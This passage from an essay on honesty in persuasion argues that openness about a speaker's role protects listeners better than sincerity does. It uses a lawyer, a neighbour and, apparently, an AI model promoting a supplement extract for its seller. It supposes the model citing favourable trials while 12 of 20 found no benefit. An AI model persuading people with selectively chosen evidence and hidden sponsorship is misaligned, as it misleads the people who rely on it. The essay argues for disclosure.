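Sincerity also protects listeners less than it might seem to. Suppose Maria's neighbor has read about the same five trials, has never heard of the others, and recommends the extract in the same words. He is sincere and accurate, but Maria ends up with the same false belief. Yet a strict duty of sincerity would forbid debating contests and much of what defense lawyers do.

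Openness about the speaker's role solves the second problem and part of the first. A lawyer can fairly argue a case she privately doubts because everyone knows this is her job. The neighbor could say that he has read about only five trials and doesn't know how many there were. The model could say that it speaks for the company that sells the extract, and that 12 of the 20 trials found no benefit. It could still make the best case it has, but a listener who weighed all of this properly would trust the extract less than she did before the conversation.
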